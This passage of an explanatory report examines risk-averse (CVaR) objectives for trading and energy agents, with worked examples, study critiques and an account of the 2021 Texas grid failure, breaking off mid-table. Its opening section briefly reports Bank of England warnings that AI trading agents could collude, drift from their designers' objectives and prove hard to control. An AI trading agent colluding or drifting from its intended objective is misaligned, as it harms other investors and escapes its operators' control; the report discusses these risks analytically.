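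In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Herding was among the possible risks the Bank would keep watching. The committee later criticised the Bank for a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank rejected in a letter published in April 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank wrote that it was running simulations and that its tests of AI agents would focus on herding.

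The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building the main simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank (*Project Logos*, 2026). They will compare simulated portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models, and look for conditions that make the managers' decisions more or less alike. The project had not published results as of June 2026.

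Later that month, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) set out the Bank's position in more detail. Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a stressed market, especially if their objectives drift from what their designers or the public want. Possible safeguards included circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the whole market.

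By November 2026 the Bank's warnings were firmer. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall now warned of collusion and threats to the supply of liquidity as well as higher volatility. Two weeks later the Bank of England said in its stability report that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and the dynamics between them. It also warned that financial firms were becoming more closely connected through common technologies and providers.

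The Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the financial firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The committee also recognised that problems could arise even when every agent does what its designers intended. This happens in Kohli's model, where each volatility target works as intended.

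### Could an agent's objective include the market?

Breeden asked in a speech whether agents' objective functions could include public policy goals. In 2024, Hall had similarly suggested that firms might train trading agents to respect the regulators' rule book, much as the AI company Anthropic trains its language models to follow a written constitution. But the agents in these simulations can all sell together without breaking a rule, so a public goal would have to cover the effect of lawful trades on everyone else.

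In Wang and Saxena's market, an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents when trading is calm. This costs the seller at most $36, but the 119,700 shares held by the other 399 agents lose about $14,000 in value until buyers bring the price back. An agent that minimises its own CVaR ignores nearly all of this loss. An objective that charged the agent for the whole loss would make it sell more slowly or less often, in line with the economist's argument for full pricing.

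The right charge depends on what the other agents are doing, because selling does harm only when others are selling too and helps to steady the market when they are buying. An agent would therefore need to know the combined trades of many competing firms, but no firm can see these or would willingly disclose its own. Kohli proposes that firms add up their clients' trades in encrypted form and release only the total, with random noise added to protect individual clients. In the simulation, a participation breaker that used this noisy total worked as well as one with exact figures when ten million clients took part. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the breaker on many additional days.

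A learning agent could receive the same total as an input and be penalized for adding to it, but neither study tried this. The studies also don't show whether firms would choose to adopt such an objective. Kohli changed all agents' settings at once, so the runs don't show what happens to the clients of a single firm that sells slowly while its competitors still sell immediately. If those clients do worse, a firm has a reason to keep the faster rule, and a regulator would have to require every firm to change.

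## Wind farms, microgrids and traders that bid under uncertainty

In the simulated stock markets, cautious agents harmed other investors by selling at the same time. A cautious electricity producer instead promises to sell less power than it expects to generate, which protects it from large losses but may raise the price that everyone else pays.

### Selling power before it exists

Many wholesale electricity markets have two stages. In the forward market, usually held the day before, producers promise to deliver a certain amount of energy in each hour. A second market, called the spot, real-time or balancing market, settles the differences close to delivery. A producer that generates less than it promised has to buy the missing energy, usually at a high price, while one that generates more sells the surplus, usually at a low price. For a wind farm, the main danger is overbidding, or promising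 more energy than the wind turns out to supply.

Suppose a farm's output $W$ in one hour tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 MWh. The forward price is 50 per MWh, each missing MWh costs 110, and each surplus MWh earns 20. If the farm promises $q$, its profit is

$$50q + 20\max(W-q,0) - 110\max(q-W,0).$$

If the farm promises one more MWh and can deliver it, the farm gains 30, because it sells that MWh at 50 instead of 20. If it can't deliver, it loses 60, because it has to buy at 110 what it sold at 50. A farm that maximises its average profit should therefore raise its promise until the chance of falling short is 30/(30 + 60), or one third. That happens at 33 MWh, below the average output of 50.

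This farm still loses up to 2,000 in a calm hour. In the worst 5% of cases, its output is below 5 MWh. If the farm maximizes only its average profit in those cases, the same rule applies within them, and it promises a third of 5 MWh, or 1.7 MWh. If it instead puts 80% of the weight on its overall average profit and 20% on the mean of the worst 5%, it promises as much as it would if there were an extra 20% chance of almost no wind. Its promise $q$ then solves $0.8 \times q/100 + 0.2 = 1/3$, which gives 16.7 MWh.

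| What the farm does | Promise (MWh) | Average profit | Mean of worst 5% | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises its average output | 50 | 1,375 | −2,725 | 50% |
| Maximises average profit | 33.3 | 1,500 | −1,725 | 33% |
| Puts 20% weight on the worst 5% | 16.7 | 1,375 | −725 | 17% |
| Considers only the worst 5% | 1.7 | 1,049 | 75 | 1.7% |

The mixed objective lowers average profit by 125 and improves the tail by 1,000. Moving to the pure tail objective lowers average profit by another 326 and improves the tail by only 800. It also takes the farm almost entirely out of the forward market, because it depends only on the worst 5% of cases. This is why applications usually mix the average with CVaR.

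The mix is hard to set, though, because putting slightly too much weight on the tail leaves the farm selling very little in advance. The farm promises 26 MWh with a weight of 10% on the tail, but only 5 MWh with 30%.

### Rivals whose bids move the price

So far the forward price has been fixed. In a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as the total rises. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when each firm's quantity is the best one for its own mix of average profit and CVaR, given what the others sell.

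Let two farms like the one above share a forward market where the price is $70 - 0.3(q_1+q_2)$. A farm that maximises its average profit sells until the extra revenue from one more MWh equals the expected cost of covering it:

$$70 - 0.3(2q_i + q_j) = 20 + 0.9q_i.$$

If the farm puts a 20% weight on the worst 5% of cases, the right-hand side becomes $38 + 0.72q_i$, because cases in which it has to buy at 110 then count for more.

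| Farms | Promises (MWh) | Forward price | Average profit | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cautious | 27.8 each | 53.3 | 1,579 each | −1,299 each |
| First cautious | 17.5 and 29.8 | 55.8 | 1,488 and 1,668 | −671 and −1,342 |
| Both cautious | 19.8 each | 58.1 | 1,578 each | −749 each |

If only the first farm is cautious, its average profit falls by 91 and its rival's rises by 89. The rival sells more at a higher price and takes on slightly more tail risk. If both are cautious, their average profit barely changes, their tail losses shrink by 42%, and buyers pay 9% more. This looks like an agreement to hold back supply, although each farm is only protecting itself.

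### Equilibria that researchers computed

Researchers have computed CVaR equilibria for energy markets since 2016, and Ghaemi and colleagues review the main studies. Several of these studies replace the unknown distribution of wind and demand with a finite sample of scenarios. An algorithm then adjusts the firms' bids until they reach an equilibrium.

In the earliest of these, Li and colleagues (2016) studied microgrids (small local networks with their own generation) that sell in a forward and a spot market. As the price of risk rose, microgrids that relied on wind bid less. Those that relied on demand response, in which customers change their consumption, bid more because their supply was more certain. The middle row of the table above shows the same shift.

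A second study by Li and colleagues (2017) used data from the Australian energy market. Its microgrids were less likely to miss their commitments and did better economically than when they used strategies that ignored uncertainty. He and colleagues (2021) computed risk-sensitive bids for several competing wind farms. Lin and colleagues (2021) computed such bids for virtual power plants, which are groups of small generators and consumers that trade as one. Their study also used Australian cases and reported less overbidding and high use of renewable energy.

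These results are weaker evidence for CVaR than they seem, because both studies by Li and colleagues compared it with a model that ignores uncertainty, like the farm that promises its average output of 50 MWh. That farm can cut its chance of a shortfall from 50% to 33% just by taking uncertainty into account when it maximises its average profit. Measuring what CVaR adds requires comparing it with a risk-neutral firm that knows its output is uncertain.

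Heidari, Bansal and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Strategic risk aversion of smart energy hubs in the joined energy markets*. They modelled energy hubs, sites that produce and convert both gas and electricity, and found that linked gas and electricity markets were economically more vulnerable under CVaR.

Their market gives the hubs a lot of power over prices. In one example without CVaR, two hubs earned 34,392 and 882 over a day when they bid at cost, and 143,302 and 50,728 when both bid strategically. A change in one firm's bids therefore has large effects on the others, so caution could easily do damage. The size of the effect is doubtful, however. Heidari and colleagues reduced 1,000 simulated scenarios of wind and sun to ten, and if the CVaR calculation used the same ten, its tail consists of one or two.

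### Who pays for a firm's caution

Kazempour and Pinson (2016), in *Effects of Risk Aversion on Market Outcomes*, show in more detail how caution spreads costs. They computed equilibria for one hour in a market with 14 conventional producers, two wind producers and a fixed demand of 2,992.5 MW. Each producer maximises its expected profit plus a multiple of its mean profit in the worst 5% of outcomes. All take the price as given, so none withholds power to raise it.

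| Cautious producers | Day-ahead price (€/MWh) | Expected system cost (€) | Wasted wind (MW) | First wind producer, mean of worst 5% (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.48 | 25,863 | 15 | −3,398 |
| One conventional | 16.56 | 25,898 | 15 | −3,349 |
| Two conventional | 16.76 | 26,057 | 36 | −17,653 |
| Both wind | 16.60 | 26,443 | 48 | 1,276 |
| Both wind and two conventional | 17.84 | 27,151 | 108 | −779 |

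When one conventional producer became cautious, it stopped selling in the day-ahead market, and its average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes fell from €2,264 to zero. Those sales went to a risk-neutral competitor, whose loss by the same measure rose from €1,644 to €4,654. The risk shifted to the competitor and grew, while prices barely changed.

The wind producers are affected when two flexible conventional plants are cautious. Such plants help the system by cutting their output when there is more wind than planned. But a plant that has sold nothing in advance has no output to cut, so more wind is wasted. Both wind producers' tail losses grew more than fourfold, although neither had changed its attitude to risk.

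When wind producers were cautious, their combined day-ahead sales fell from 758 to 355 MW. The first producer's tail loss became a gain, but its expected profit fell by 27%. Conventional plants filled the gap in the day-ahead plan, which raised the system's cost by 2%. When both wind and conventional producers were cautious, the system cost 5% more than in the risk-neutral case and buyers paid 8% more.

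No customers lost power in any of the five cases. The market had 3,405 MW of conventional capacity, more than total demand, so these cases were a poor test of whether caution causes physical shortages. The tail figures also come from only 48 wind scenarios, so the worst 5% contains fewer than three.

Market power makes the effect on prices stronger. Ashour Novirdoust, Hoffmann-Willers and Keutz (2025), in *Optimal bidding of uncertain renewable electricity in sequential markets*, derive a formula for how much $N$ equal renewable producers sell day-ahead in total:

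$$q = \frac{N\mu - \lambda\sigma^2(ad+b-2a\mu)}{N+1+\lambda\sigma^2 a}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of total renewable output, $d$ is demand, and other plants have a marginal cost of $b$ plus $a$ times their output. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how strongly the producers dislike variance. The study uses variance in place of CVaR because the two moved closely together in its simulations.

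In the study's illustrative example, expected renewable output is 40 and demand is 100. Two risk-neutral producers together sell 26.7 day-ahead, and the day-ahead price is 5.3 higher than the expected later price. If the two producers are risk-averse, they sell 22.2 and the price gap grows to 7.1. With ten producers, risk aversion widens the gap only from 1.5 to 2.0. The case with few sellers is relevant in Germany, where the ten largest marketers of wind power held 63% of installed wind capacity in 2024.

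If conventional plants can adjust freely at the last minute, the higher price only moves money from buyers to producers. Otherwise, caution combined with market power also wastes resources. The higher price benefits small competitors that sell their full expected output.

In this model, the effect of risk aversion disappears as the number of producers grows without limit, which seems to contradict Kazempour and Pinson. The effect disappears partly because the variance of a producer's profit falls with the square of its size, so a fixed aversion to variance hardly affects a tiny firm. Kazempour and Pinson's producers take prices as given but are large enough for profit variance to matter to them.

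*On stochastic auctions in risk-averse electricity markets with uncertain supply* (2018) also finds that risk-averse generators commit too little in advance, which lowers total welfare. It describes a market that could reduce this loss by letting generators and the system operator insure each other through contracts that pay out in particular outcomes, such as a calm day. If their views of risk overlap enough, each generator behaves as if it were only as cautious as the least cautious participant.

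Another option is to apply the risk measure to the whole system's cost. *A Risk Aware Two-Stage Market Mechanism for Electricity with Renewable Generation* (Dahlin and Jain, 2020) puts CVaR in the central planner's objective and leaves the generators risk-neutral. It proves that prices exist at which the generators' own choices match the planner's risk-averse plan. The proof assumes that generators don't try to manipulate the price, so it doesn't address the Cournot problem.

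### A learned bidder for a power plant

Researchers calculated all of these equilibria from a full description of the market, including every firm's costs and the distribution of the wind. A learning agent has no such description and may settle on a different outcome. The review lists only two energy studies that trained several agents with CVaR. Munir and colleagues (2021) did so for microgrids that power computing networks. In *Nash Equilibrium Estimation and Analysis in Joint Peer-to-Peer Electricity and Carbon Emission*, Zhu, Chan and colleagues studied microgrids that trade electricity and emission permits and adapt to their rivals' bids. Both studies used learning mainly to find an equilibrium.

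Two later studies give more evidence on how learned caution affects profits, but they test one trader at a time on recorded prices. *MARS-DA* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) presents a system that sells the output of a simulated 100 MW gas plant. The system was trained on hourly prices from 2018 to 2021 from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, and tested on prices from 2022 and the year starting in September 2024.

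The system chooses what share of the plant's capacity to sell day-ahead, and the rest goes to the real-time market. It has three learned parts:

1. A "safe" agent earns reward for profit made with day-ahead sales and pays a penalty for using the real-time market.
2. A "speculator" agent has the opposite incentives.
3. A controller observes prices, volatility and forecast demand, and decides how much weight each agent's proposal gets.

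The two agents therefore advise the same plant, and no rival firm bids in the market. The plant has enough fuel to deliver everything it sells, so the danger is a bad real-time price rather than overbidding.

The controller's reward for an hourly profit $\pi$ is

$$\frac{\pi}{1000} - \frac{5}{2}\Big(\frac{\pi}{100}\Big)^2.$$

Chen and colleagues intend this to approximate a penalty on variance, but it penalises all large results, good or bad. If $\pi$ is in dollars, the reward is highest at a profit of $2 an hour, but the plant made about $6,900 an hour in 2022. A gain of that size would score almost as badly as an equal loss. The program may use larger units than the paper gives, which would make the formula more sensible.

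Chen and colleagues compared the system with four others. One was a version of the training method PPO that optimises the CVaR of the worst 5%. The others were ordinary PPO, another learning method called SAC, and a planner that uses 24-hour average prices without learning. The table gives total profit and maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak:

| Method | Profit, 2022 | Drawdown, 2022 | Profit, 2024–25 | Drawdown, 2024–25 |
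|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-DA | $60.1m | 2.8% | $4.45m | 8.1% |
| PPO with CVaR | $61.5m | 4.0% | $2.86m | 55.9% |
| PPO | $67.6m | 6.8% | $1.46m | 60.2% |
| SAC | $62.4m | 3.2% | $1.70m | 55.5% |
| Planner | $60.7m | 36.8% | $1.15m | 61.6% |

MARS-DA's performance was more impressive in the second test, where conditions had changed so much that every method earned over 90% less than in 2022. It made the most money and had by far the smallest drawdown.

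The comparison between the two PPO agents is more informative about CVaR itself. In 2022 the CVaR version earned 9% less than ordinary PPO and had a smaller drawdown. By 2024–25 the market had changed, and optimising the tail of past results did little to prevent a large loss. The CVaR version earned about twice as much as ordinary PPO in that period, but its drawdown was still 56%.

It isn't clear why MARS-DA did better. In 2022 it had the highest Sharpe ratio but came fourth of five on the Sortino ratio, which penalises only downside variation. Ordinary PPO had the highest Sortino ratio. Much of MARS-DA's steadiness that year therefore came from having fewer unusually good hours.

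Chen and colleagues attribute the results to the controller, which they say moves away from speculation when prices become volatile. But the correlation between volatility and the speculator's weight was only −0.075 in 2022. A version that always gave both agents equal weight earned more than the full system that year ($77.5 million), with a drawdown of 3.7%. Chen and colleagues report the full system's drawdown as 0.9% in the text and 2.8% in the table, so the size of the controller's benefit is uncertain. They report no CVaR or other measure of the worst hours for any method.

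### Gas traders with adjustable caution

In *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the risk measure. At the main Dutch trading hub, their agents traded gas futures, which are contracts to buy or sell gas at a set price on a later date. The data cover 2017 to 2022, including the turmoil after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An agent could buy or sell up to three contracts a day and hold at most ten in either direction.

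The study compared three distributional reinforcement learning methods, C51, QR-DQN and IQN, with five baselines. Four baselines were versions of DQN, which learns only average results. The fifth was a price-forecasting model from a company that supplies energy-trading strategies. The study ran four 90-day tests of each agent, with no trading costs.

With the average as its objective, C51 made a mean profit of 882 per test, 33% more than the best baseline's 664. (The unit is euros per MWh, summed over the contracts held.) The study then trained each method on the CVaR of different shares of the worst outcomes. It measured caution by how often an agent held at least seven contracts in a volatile market, as a percentage of the figure for an agent that always held ten:

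| Outcomes that count | C51 profit | C51 risky days | IQN profit | IQN risky days | QR-DQN profit | QR-DQN risky days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (average) | 882 | 43% | 666 | 61% | 681 | 50% |
| Worst 90% | 596 | 36% | 757 | 58% | 752 | 57% |
| Worst 70% | 777 | 32% | 684 | 45% | 873 | 67% |
| Worst 50% | 398 | 22% | 357 | 32% | 688 | 67% |
| Worst 30% | 242 | 35% | 266 | 13% | 934 | 60% |
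| Worst 10% | 143 | 14% | 209 | 21% | 671 | 64% |

For C51 and IQN, a stricter objective generally meant fewer risky days and less profit, much as in the wind-farm example. QR-DQN, however, took more risk with every CVaR objective than with the average. All three methods optimised the same risk measure, so the choice of measure doesn't guarantee cautious behaviour, which also depends on how the algorithm estimates the distribution.

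The averages also hide how much the IQN agent trained on the worst 10% varied across its four tests. In three of them, it had no profit, no loss and no risky days, which suggests that it had nearly or completely stopped trading. In the fourth, it had 86% of the possible risky days.

Hêche and colleagues count risky days but don't report tail losses, and the count is a poor substitute. The C51 agent trained on the worst 10% had the largest loss of any agent in any test, 470, yet it had only 3% of the possible risky days in that test. The count excludes positions of six contracts or fewer and markets that had been calm, and an agent can lose a lot of money in either case.

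## Microgrids that must keep supplying power, and the Texas storm of 2021

A wind farm that generates less than it promised can buy the missing energy, so it loses only money. A local network that runs short may have to disconnect some customers, which operators call load shedding. An agent can learn to avoid load shedding only if its designer specifies how bad it is.

### Three microgrids and one connection

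In *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to run neighbouring microgrids in a simulation. Each microgrid has solar panels, a 300 kW gas turbine, a 400 kWh battery and homes to supply. Every hour, its agent sets the battery's power and the turbine's output, then buys any shortfall from the main grid or sells any surplus to it. The microgrids don't trade with each other, but together they can buy at most 900 kW. If they need more, some customers lose power, and the system pays a penalty of 10 yuan per kWh.

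The turbine can raise its output by only 100 kW an hour, so the agent has to prepare for the evening. Between 15:00 and 17:00, turbine power costs 1.01 yuan per kWh and grid power only 0.775. If the agent leaves the turbine off until the peak begins at 17:00, the turbine needs three hours to reach full power. If the connection is already full, that delay can leave customers 300 kWh short, for a penalty of 3,000 yuan.

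Starting two hours early costs about 71 yuan extra, but the turbine then saves 54 yuan because grid power costs 1.189 during the peak, so the precaution costs 17 yuan on an ordinary day. In this simplified case, a risk-neutral agent should start early if the chance of a full connection is above 0.6%, and an agent that minimises 90% CVaR should start early if it is above 0.06%. Starting early also leaves more of the connection for the other two microgrids, so the safe action helps the group, as it did for the cooks in the kitchen games.

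### How the critic makes the agents cautious

During training, the agents share a critic, a network that predicts future results from the current situation. For each microgrid, it predicts 32 levels of future reward, from very bad to very good, and combines them level by level:

$$\theta(s,\omega_j)=\sum_i k_i(s)\,\theta_i(o_i,\omega_j).$$

Here $\theta_i(o_i,\omega_j)$ is microgrid $i$'s predicted result at level $\omega_j$, and the weights $k_i(s)$ depend on the state of the whole system. The CVaR estimate $V(s)$ is the average of the worst tenth of the combined levels, about three of the 32. This method assumes the microgrids' bad outcomes always coincide, which is reasonable for neighbours under the same clouds.

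The agents then learn from the signal

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the hour, the negative of all costs. If charging a battery at midday costs money now but makes the worst evenings less bad, $V$ improves and training makes that action more likely. All three agents learn from the same signal, so each gets credit for protecting its neighbours' customers.

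After training, each agent acts on its own observations and on a memory that all three can read. Zhang and colleagues describe this as coordination without explicit communication, but the memory's contents still have to travel between sites, so the agents would need a working data link in an emergency.

The evidence that the agents become cautious comes from the experiment, because the paper's convergence proof doesn't explain it. The proof treats $V$ as a baseline, which reduces noise in training without changing which policy is best. If $V$ did only that, the agents would learn to optimise the average and the CVaR would make no difference. But the algorithm also uses $V(s_{t+1})$ in place of future results, which affects what the agents learn.

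### Less load shedding at a higher cost

Zhang and colleagues compared their full method with two risk-neutral methods, QMIX and MAPPO (a multi-agent version of PPO), and with R-MAPPO, which adds the CVaR critic to MAPPO but has no shared memory. Each simulation lasts a week:

| Method | Total cost (yuan) | Energy cut off, CVaR (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 174,817 | 687 |
| MAPPO | 173,537 | 471 |
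| R-MAPPO, 90% CVaR | 178,235 | 69 |
| Full method, 90% CVaR | 176,677 | 73 |
| Full method, 50% CVaR | 175,953 | 163 |

Compared with MAPPO, the full method reduced the tail of load shedding by 84.5% and raised the cost by 1.8%. This is one of the clearer results in favour of a CVaR objective, because it measures harm directly and compares the method with learners that are already penalised for average harm.

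The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CVaR, though, because R-MAPPO also has a different kind of critic from MAPPO. Testing the new critic with an average objective would have separated the two changes. The paper gives only one figure per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The extra cost is small as a percentage but large per kWh of load shedding avoided. If all load shedding happens in the worst tenth of weeks, the full method avoids about 40 kWh of it in an average week and costs 3,140 yuan more, or 79 yuan per kWh. That is on top of the 10-yuan penalty, which the paper already includes in total cost. Whether this is worth paying depends on how an outage affects people, which the simulation does not model.

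### How rare were the test weeks?

Zhang and colleagues used three months of data and set aside the last two weeks for testing. They generated 1,000 random scenarios and used a clustering method to reduce them to 20 for training and 20 for testing. The test scenarios were new to the agents, but nothing suggests that they were rarer or more severe than the training ones. The description also does not make clear whether the test scenarios came from the two reserved weeks or from the training data.

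Clustering also tends to remove extremes. If 20 scenarios represent 1,000, each one stands for 50 on average, so an exceptionally bad week is mostly averaged out with the others in its group. It is also unclear how many scenarios the tail contains. The CVaR formula combines 20 solar patterns with 20 demand patterns, so the worst tenth would contain 40 of the 400 combinations. But the description of the experiment mentions only 20 test scenarios, and the worst tenth of those would contain two.

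The main grid and the turbines never fail in these scenarios. Judging from the reported costs, the three microgrids use about 1,425 kW on average, and their turbines can supply 900 kW. Without the main grid or any sun, full batteries would supply the difference for a little over two hours. The experiment therefore tests preparation for an evening of high demand and provides little evidence about a long regional blackout.

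### The tail of a household's bill

Customers can also suffer a large financial loss even when their power stays on. *Towards Affordable Energy* (Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DR-Gym, a simulation in which a utility pays households to use less electricity when supply is tight. Each hour, the agent offers 50 households a credit of up to 10 cents per kWh. Its reward combines the utility's revenue, customers' costs, stress on the grid and the CVaR of household bills.

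The trained agent reduced the 95% CVaR of bills by 18–24% compared with a policy that never offers credits. But households pay a fixed 15 cents per kWh, and the credit applies to all the electricity they use, so a constant credit of 5 cents would cut every bill by at least a third. The CVaR may therefore have fallen only because credits lower all bills. Testing this would require a comparison with a learner that ignores CVaR, which the experiment did not include.

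The fixed rate also moves the main risk to the utility. If the wholesale price reaches $9 per kWh, the household still pays 15 cents and the utility loses $8.85 on each kWh it sells. The very large bills after the Texas storm went to customers on plans whose rates followed the wholesale price. Texas has since banned such plans. DR-Gym was partly a response to those bills, but its households can't receive similar ones because they pay a fixed rate.

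### Costly hours, alone or in a row

Most CVaR agents in the earlier sections try to limit the tail risk of a total, such as the profit from a trade or the cost of a week. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) limits the tail risk of the cost in a single period, for a system that runs indefinitely. If a period is an hour, 90% CVaR is the average cost of the most expensive tenth of all hours.

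The method learns from one continuous run. It keeps an estimate of the current policy's VaR, learns the value of each action given that estimate, and gradually shifts the policy towards the best actions. Moving gradually matters because every change in the policy also changes the VaR.

In the energy-storage test, which uses synthetic data, the agent charges or discharges a battery before it knows the period's renewable generation and demand. Wang and colleagues calculated the CVaR of all 216 fixed policies, and their method found a policy with the lowest CVaR in 29 or 30 of 30 runs, depending on how long it explored first.

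This shows that the method can find the right answer in a small problem, but not that using CVaR is better than using the average, because the best policy also has the lowest average cost. In that policy's worst tenth of periods, the battery is always charging while demand exceeds generation by a wide margin. The resulting cost is a routine expense for the battery's owner, and no customer loses power because the main network covers every shortage.

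The criterion also doesn't account for whether bad periods are consecutive. Seventy separate hours without power count the same as seventy in a row, although a home that can stay warm through separate one-hour outages may get cold during a seventy-hour one.

The three objectives therefore protect different people:

| Study | Tail that the objective limits | Who bears the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
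| Zhang and colleagues | Future costs of the whole group, including the penalty for load shedding | Customers whose losses exceed the penalty |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Household bills | The utility, which pays the wholesale price |
| Wang and colleagues | The battery owner's cost in a single period | The owner, if costly periods come together |

The microgrid objective also sums energy across all customers, so it gives the same score whether outages are shared or always fall on the same street.

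### The storm of February 2021

The Texas winter storm of 2021 shows how much these choices matter. It is a well-documented example of the kind of loss that learning agents would need to avoid, although human operators ran the grid. The main official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids.

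Freezing weather reached Texas on 8 February. Ice stopped wind turbines, and gas wells froze or shut down, which left gas-fired power plants short of fuel. On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Temperatures kept falling, and power plants with another 6,000 MW of capacity failed or reduced their output in about three hours.

A power grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. When supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 Hz, and generators disconnect to protect themselves if it stays too low. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, came within minutes of losing the whole system:

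| Time on 15 February | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | ERCOT declares an emergency as reserves run low |
| 1:20 a.m. | It orders the first 1,000 MW of load shedding |
| 1:51 a.m. | Frequency falls below 59.4 Hz, where generators may disconnect after nine minutes |
| 1:55 a.m. | Frequency rises above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds |
| 2:00 a.m. | Total load shedding ordered reaches 10,500 MW |
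| 7:00 p.m. | Load shedding peaks at 20,000 MW |

If the frequency had stayed low for the full nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation could have disconnected, possibly blacking out the entire Texas grid. Load shedding prevented that, but it also cut power to some gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further. FERC and NERC couldn't determine how large this effect was.

For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of capacity was unavailable, nearly half of the record winter demand. ERCOT shed load for over 70 hours. It had planned for much smaller and shorter cuts that would rotate between neighbourhoods. But operators had to keep power on for circuits that served hospitals and those reserved for automatic emergency cuts. Some operators had no other circuits left to rotate the cuts through, so the same customers stayed without power for hours or days.

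More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died. Most of the deaths were connected to the outages, and the causes included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The wholesale price stayed at its cap of $9,000 per MWh for over 72 hours, and some households received bills of more than $10,000, according to Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues. Brazos Electric, a power cooperative that supplied local utilities, filed for bankruptcy on 1 March after ERCOT billed it about $2 billion.

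Pricing the harm in advance would have been difficult. FERC and NERC cite an estimate by analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that values lost electricity at $6,733 per MWh for firms and $117.60 per MWh, or about 12 cents per kWh, for households. An agent that used the household figure as a penalty would have found it far cheaper to disconnect homes than to buy power at $9 per kWh. The same method values the whole outage at $4.3 billion, while another estimate puts the direct and indirect losses at $80–130 billion, and neither includes a value for the deaths.

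### What earlier data would have contained

Before the winter, ERCOT prepared an extreme scenario with very high demand and 13,953 MW of plant outages, which was its estimate of the 95th percentile of outages. That percentile is a VaR, so it didn't measure how much worse the remaining 5% of cases could be. The average loss of generation during the storm's worst two days was about 2.4 times as large, although the two figures don't count outages in quite the same way.

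The scenario still left 1,352 MW in reserve because it assumed normal wind output. ERCOT considered very low wind only in a separate scenario. Combining the two would have produced a shortfall of 3,927 MW. ERCOT could therefore have foreseen a shortage from its existing data, but one much smaller than the 20,000 MW it eventually had to shed.

A CVaR would also have depended on how many years it covered. FERC and NERC compare the storm with three earlier cold spells. The figures don't all cover the same area. The unavailable capacity for 2014 is for the southeastern United States, and the durations for 2011 and 2021 are for Texas:

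| Event | Capacity unavailable at worst (MW) | Maximum load shedding (MW) | Duration of load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 14,702 | 5,412 | 7.4 hours |
| January 2014 | 9,800 | 300 | 3 hours |
| January 2018 | 15,600 | 0 | None |
| February 2021 | 65,622 | 23,418 | Over 70 hours |

ERCOT based its estimate of typical outages on the three previous winters. It shed no load in those winters, so a CVaR of load shedding calculated from them would have been zero at every confidence level.

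Ten winters of data would have included February 2011, when ERCOT shed 4,000 MW, according to Power Magazine. Over 7.4 hours, customers lost at most about 29,600 MWh. At the 90% level, the worst tenth of ten winters is that one winter, so the CVaR is no more than this loss. The Dallas analysts assumed an average cut of 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours in 2021, or 987,000 MWh. This is 33 times as much, so even a very cautious agent with a decade of data would have prepared for a far smaller emergency.

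Older prices would also have been misleading. The price cap in 2011 was $3,000 per MWh, so data from that year could not have included a price of $9,000.

### Rare events inside and outside the data

Some rare events are in the data but seldom appear in training. An agent trained on the ten winters could have largely ignored February 2011 as an outlier. A CVaR objective gives such an event more weight, and drawing more training examples from the tail helps the agent learn from it. The microgrid experiment is mostly evidence about this kind of event.

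The outage data included no blackout like the one in 2021, but FERC and NERC found that Texas had been about as cold or colder in 1983 and 1989. A planner could have applied those temperatures to a model of the modern grid, which depends more on gas, and looked for failures that had not yet happened.

Such a model would have needed realistic information about the power plants. Across the wider region the storm affected, 81% of freezing-related outages happened at temperatures that the plants should have withstood according to their stated designs. A simulation that relied on those stated limits would have shown many of the plants still running. Plants had already failed in the 2011 freeze, so the planner could have assumed that many would fail together and tested even worse cases. A CVaR objective could have given weight to those cases only once someone had added them to the simulation.

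Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues simulated a week resembling the Texas storm by making price spikes more frequent. They used that week to check the price model but did not test the trained agent on it. Their simulated utility can always buy more power if it pays enough, whereas during the storm ERCOT ran out of power to buy at any price.

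## Planning a merge or a crossing when other drivers react

A car joining a motorway has a few seconds to plan, whereas a grid operator can see a cold front coming days ahead. The main unknown for the car is what another driver will do, which depends partly on what the car does.

### A merge as a game

Suppose a self-driving car on a slip road is level with a car in the main lane, and both are travelling at the same speed. The self-driving car can speed up and go first, or slow down and join behind. Let each cost be roughly a number of seconds lost, with emergency braking counted as 22:

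| Self-driving car's choice | Other driver yields | Other driver doesn't yield |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive merge | 2 | 22 |
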